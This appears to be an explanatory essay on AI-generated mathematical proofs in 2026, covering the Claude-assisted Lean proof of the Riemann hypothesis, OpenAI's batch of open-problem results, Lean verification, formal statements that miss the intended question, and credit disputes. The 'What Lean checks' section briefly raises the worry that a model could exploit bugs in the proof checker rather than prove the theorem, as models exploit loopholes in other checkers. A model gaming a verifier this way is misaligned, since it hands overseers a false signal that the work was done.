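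On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's Claude models. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives its length as 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. The argument adapts a method that had settled a simpler version of the problem, and Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for adapting it. Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof together for about six weeks, so it doesn't show what Claude could have done alone.

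OpenAI's results come closer to showing what a model can do alone. On October 6, the company released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all of them came from a single agent with a single prompt. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The table gives counts that Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* four days after the release.

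| | Number or share |
|---|---|
| Problems posed to the model | about 4,000 |
| Problems with a published result | 372 |
| Fully solved, according to OpenAI | 63% of the 372 |
| Solved in special cases | another 27% |
| With a complete Lean certificate | 42% |
| Solved by a counterexample | 21% |
| Proofs withdrawn | 3 |
| Proofs that needed repairs | 14 |

One of these papers proves that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, which limits the error in the estimated number of primes up to *x* to roughly *x*^(7/8). For primes up to 10²⁴, that allows an error of about 10²¹, which the Riemann hypothesis would reduce to about 10¹². This paper was an exception to OpenAI's usual procedure, and Leech and colleagues suspect that it took far more than three hours of computing.

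### What Lean checks

In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements. For example, "36 is even" follows from "6 is even" and "if 6 is even, then 36 is even". If either of those is missing, "36 is even" has no support, and neither does anything that depends on it.

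Mathematicians almost never write proofs this way, because the lists would be far too long. Lean makes it practical by expanding a more convenient text into elementary steps, which a small program called the *kernel* then checks. An author can use any theorem in Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*), but must prove everything else in full. In an ordinary paper, an author can cite another paper or write "clearly" instead of giving a proof, but Lean accepts neither.

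Such a strict standard is very hard to meet through careful writing alone. If each of the 819,000 theorems and lemmas independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing an error, all of them would be right only about once in 3,600 attempts. LeCun and others made the same calculation when they argued that errors accumulate in next-token prediction. But a model working with Lean doesn't have to be right the first time, because Lean rejects a faulty lemma and the model can rewrite it. A finished proof therefore shows that the model's errors were corrected, even if it made many of them.

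The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in such bugs in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof, much as models find loopholes in other checking programs. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone had asked it to.

For the Riemann proof, volunteers ran several checkers that different people had written in different programming languages. Two of these are formally proven never to accept a false proof. The day after the release, the developers announced the result in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expressing "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

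### Vague wording, lenient graders and stored proofs

The octopus could satisfy a castaway with "Cool idea, great job!" because the castaway supplied the meaning. Lean doesn't supply missing meaning, so it rejects a proof with a vague step. It also rejects a proof that is nearly right, whereas a lenient grader could give credit to a Skill-Mix paragraph that was nearly right.

Papers without a Lean certificate don't have this protection. OpenAI's model failed on roughly 3,600 problems, and it may have written a plausible but wrong proof for many of them. If reviewers accepted wrong proofs for 1% of the 3,600, then 36 of the 372 results would have wrong proofs. The three withdrawn papers all lacked Lean code, and Aaronson noted in November that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate.

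A proof's length and correctness do not rule out retrieval. In September 2026, an internal Anthropic model wrote 13 million lines of Lean, in 11 days according to Hales, that prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, identifies the source as a 1995 exposition of the human proof. Translating that exposition into Lean was a remarkable achievement, but the model didn't have to find a new argument.

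Claude had no finished proof of the Riemann hypothesis to translate. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a partial proof, a draft of some 900 pages, with other mathematicians months earlier. But *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Masullo's approach as distinct. By Masullo's own account the draft was far from ready, so even if it had reached Claude, it would not have supplied a complete argument.

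Most of the Riemann proof's length turned out to be unnecessary. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) confirms that it proves the same five theorems. The original had 17.4 million lines, about 230 times as many, so the evidence of ability is the existence of a valid proof, and its length is a poor measure of how much thought the problem required.

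### Does the theorem match the question?

Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches what someone asked for in English. A model's understanding of its prompt matters most in getting that match right.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) uses a wrong version of Fermat's Last Theorem to illustrate the problem. The theorem is that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. The Lean code looks right, but it is about natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. If *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0, both sides are equal, so the statement is false. People would find this mistake quickly, because nobody could prove the statement.

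A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose the author accidentally required *n* to be both greater than 3 and less than 3. No number meets both conditions, so the theorem would be true only because it covers no cases, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

There was no such doubt about the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported a formal statement of it the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, and experts had checked the version in Mathlib. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly this version. But because people had already put the hypothesis into formal terms, Claude didn't have to work out what an English question meant. The proof is therefore strong evidence of mathematical ability but much weaker evidence about how well Claude interprets ordinary prompts.

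OpenAI's release is a better test of interpretation, and its results are more mixed. Xena counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, from 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and Xena's impression is that the company published some formalizations before they were complete. Still, a reader who heard that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily conclude that a computer had checked the conjecture.

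Even when the code does state the main theorem, comparing it with the English version can take a lot of work. The startup Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a large family of mathematical objects. Defining the terms in the statement takes about 5,600 lines of Lean. Xena had not met anyone who had carefully checked all of them, and considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable because most errors in the definitions would make the theorem false and therefore unprovable, but a proof would not reveal errors that make the theorem easier to prove.

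An alteration test could measure this part of understanding directly. A tester would give a model pairs of problems that differ in one condition, such as "at least three" and "more than three", and ask it to write only the formal statement of each. A model that retrieved the nearest famous theorem would write the same statement for both. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, worries about similar mistakes in ordinary proofs, where a model adds an extra assumption or applies a theorem to a case it doesn't cover. In Idrissi's experience, a great deal of sensible mathematics can surround one such mistake, and only an expert will find it.

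### Whose ideas were they?

A model may retrieve parts of a proof even when there is no finished proof to retrieve. This became a public dispute in August 2026, after OpenAI announced ten results from its Astra model. The company said there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade. Howlett's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that mathematicians soon found that there had been progress in that time.

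One result improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces with 1,000 or more dimensions. Its proof depends on an argument that Steven Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016, but OpenAI presented it as its own in the paper. Miller called this research misconduct. Another result showed that some groups, a kind of algebraic structure, can't be approximated by simpler groups in a particular way. The key step combined ideas from two papers that Andreas Thom and his coauthors had published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI changed its announcement after the complaints.

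Thom nevertheless called the second proof "creative and at the same time elementary". Francesco Fournier-Facio was stunned at first, but found it less novel after treating it as if a human had written it. Howlett concludes that the model's advantage is a superhuman patience for assembling puzzle pieces rather than a profound intellectual leap.

Failing to credit Miller was wrong regardless of how the model works. Miller's earlier work also makes "nobody had solved this" weaker evidence against retrieval than it sounds, since the hardest part of a proof may already be in print. But the model still had to find a combination that worked. Two papers don't include instructions for combining them, and most combinations would prove nothing. Human mathematicians also build new theorems mainly out of old ones, so reusing known ideas doesn't by itself make a method a shortcut.

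Some of the later proofs are also harder to describe as assembly. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked for years to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to certain problems. After reading OpenAI's proof, she told her husband that it "invents a completely new bizarre code" (messages quoted in Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026).

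### Search, persistence and failure

Models can also try far more ideas than a person would. A team of mathematicians tested research ability more systematically in First Proof, a set of ten problems collected from specialists. They paid experts to grade the answers and accepted proofs with small flaws that seemed easy to fix. Howlett (2026) reports the June results in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five problems. A system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University solved six or seven, using the same ChatGPT model but with the option to consult other companies' models when it got stuck.

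The difference is small for ten problems, but it fits the organisers' account of what helps. According to Howlett, a basic language model given an unsolved problem will respond that it is too hard or produce a nonsensical solution. The better systems use other models to check the work and prompt the first one to continue. In one case, a system succeeded with a strategy that the people who wrote the problem had thought of but found too tedious to carry out.

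Even a persistent model can't rely on blind search, though. Suppose a proof takes 20 decisions, with ten plausible options each time, making 10²⁰ possible routes. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's October results used between 1 and 20 million tokens. Even at one token per route, a model using 20 million tokens could try less than a trillionth of the routes, so it must have some way to recognise which are promising. This could be an internal model of the subject or a large collection of heuristics, and we can't tell which from the finished proof. Nesterov points out that neural networks beat chess grandmasters although nobody can explain what insight they use.

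Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, which is where search would be most useful, because a program can generate candidates and test them. Most of the other results prove general statements.

OpenAI's model produced results for about 9% of the problems posed. If 63% of those are full solutions, it solved about 6% completely. Its failures on the rest differ from a model's advice to walk to the car wash, which revealed a cue that could also have produced its correct answers. Nobody else had solved these problems either, and a reader can understand a question without being able to answer it.

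The failures suggest that the successes may be a favourable selection. Out of 4,000 open problems, a few hundred might happen to be solvable with known methods that nobody had been patient enough to try. The share solved also depends heavily on which problems the testers choose. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%.

The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that people could previously ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but that the Riemann hypothesis was the challenge people had most often named in advance. Williams quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that such problems are prized partly because people expected solving them to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

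### How much of this comes from prediction?

These proofs are only indirect evidence about whether next-token prediction leads to understanding, because the models were also trained with reinforcement learning and reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI published the amount of computing used for each result and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten problems, but its announcement doesn't describe the model's training.

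Pretraining probably supplied much of the knowledge. Howlett reports that the systems in First Proof were particularly good at finding obscure references and new uses for familiar techniques, which requires having learned from a lot of mathematical writing. A model could make little use of the ideas from Thom's papers if it had never encountered them in some form.

Reinforcement learning suits the rest especially well because a program can check a formal proof. A model can attempt millions of proofs and receive a reward only for the valid ones. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". If so, the ability may come more from having a reliable checker than from predicting text, and it may not carry over to tasks without one. Williams raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but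 struggle to plan a wedding.

Smaller experiments support both accounts. In the parity task, reinforcement learning only made a model use a method it had already learned from prediction. In the experiments with chains of operations, reinforcement learning helped models solve longer chains than any they had practised on. It isn't clear which result applies better to a model that proves theorems.

To separate the effects of prediction and reinforcement learning, researchers could compare a pretrained model with a copy that has also had reinforcement learning, giving both the same open problems, access to Lean and number of tokens. If the pretrained model found most of the same proofs, only less often, much of the ability would have come from prediction. If it never found them, however many attempts it made, reinforcement learning would have added something new. Even then, reinforcement learning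 would have started from a model trained by prediction, and might have achieved nothing without that training.

The proofs therefore give Sutskever's argument only limited support. They show that a system built on next-token prediction can do more than rearrange familiar sentences, but not that prediction alone would have been enough to produce the proofs.

### Proofs that nobody can explain

Many mathematicians accept these proofs as correct but are unsatisfied with them. The day after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson wrote that humans had understood almost none of them yet. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper too badly written to read without AI help. Two days after the Riemann proof appeared, Maier wrote that nobody could explain it from beginning to end, including Alpöge, who had chosen not to publish a prose version of more than 250,000 pages.

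Idrissi says that if an AI settled a problem that had bothered him for years, he would be interested, but the work wouldn't be "done" until he saw what made the answer true. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain the ideas and reconstruct them themselves, which may take years. Hales puts more weight on the reliability of mathematics, which formal proofs improve whether or not anyone can follow them. Idrissi agrees that just knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable.

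Mathematicians have begun work on the Riemann proof. By November 22, Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but doesn't fully prove any of them. The much shorter Lean version appeared three days later, and Alpöge expects further simplification.

People's difficulty in following a proof is weak evidence about whether the model understood it, because Lean checks proofs for validity, not clarity. A model with what Queloz and Beckmann call "opaque understanding" would produce proofs like these, but so would a vast collection of heuristics guided by a checker. Asking follow-up questions is a better test. When Moshkovitz asked Astra for reasonable versions of two central claims in the Unique Games proof, it gave them by combining statements from throughout the paper. A model that could only retrieve the nearest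 passage would not have managed that. On the other hand, Idrissi finds that models mention the key point of an argument only in passing while spending paragraphs on elementary details, which suggests they may not be able to tell which parts are important.

Aaronson's title about "stochastic parrots" jokingly mocked people who call language models that, though many readers took it literally. The proofs are evidence against the phrase when it is used to predict that a model will produce plausible filler, but not when it is used to claim that a model's words refer to nothing. Someone who makes that claim could argue that people first learn about numbers by counting real things, such as fingers and pebbles, while a model trained only on text has never counted anything outside it.
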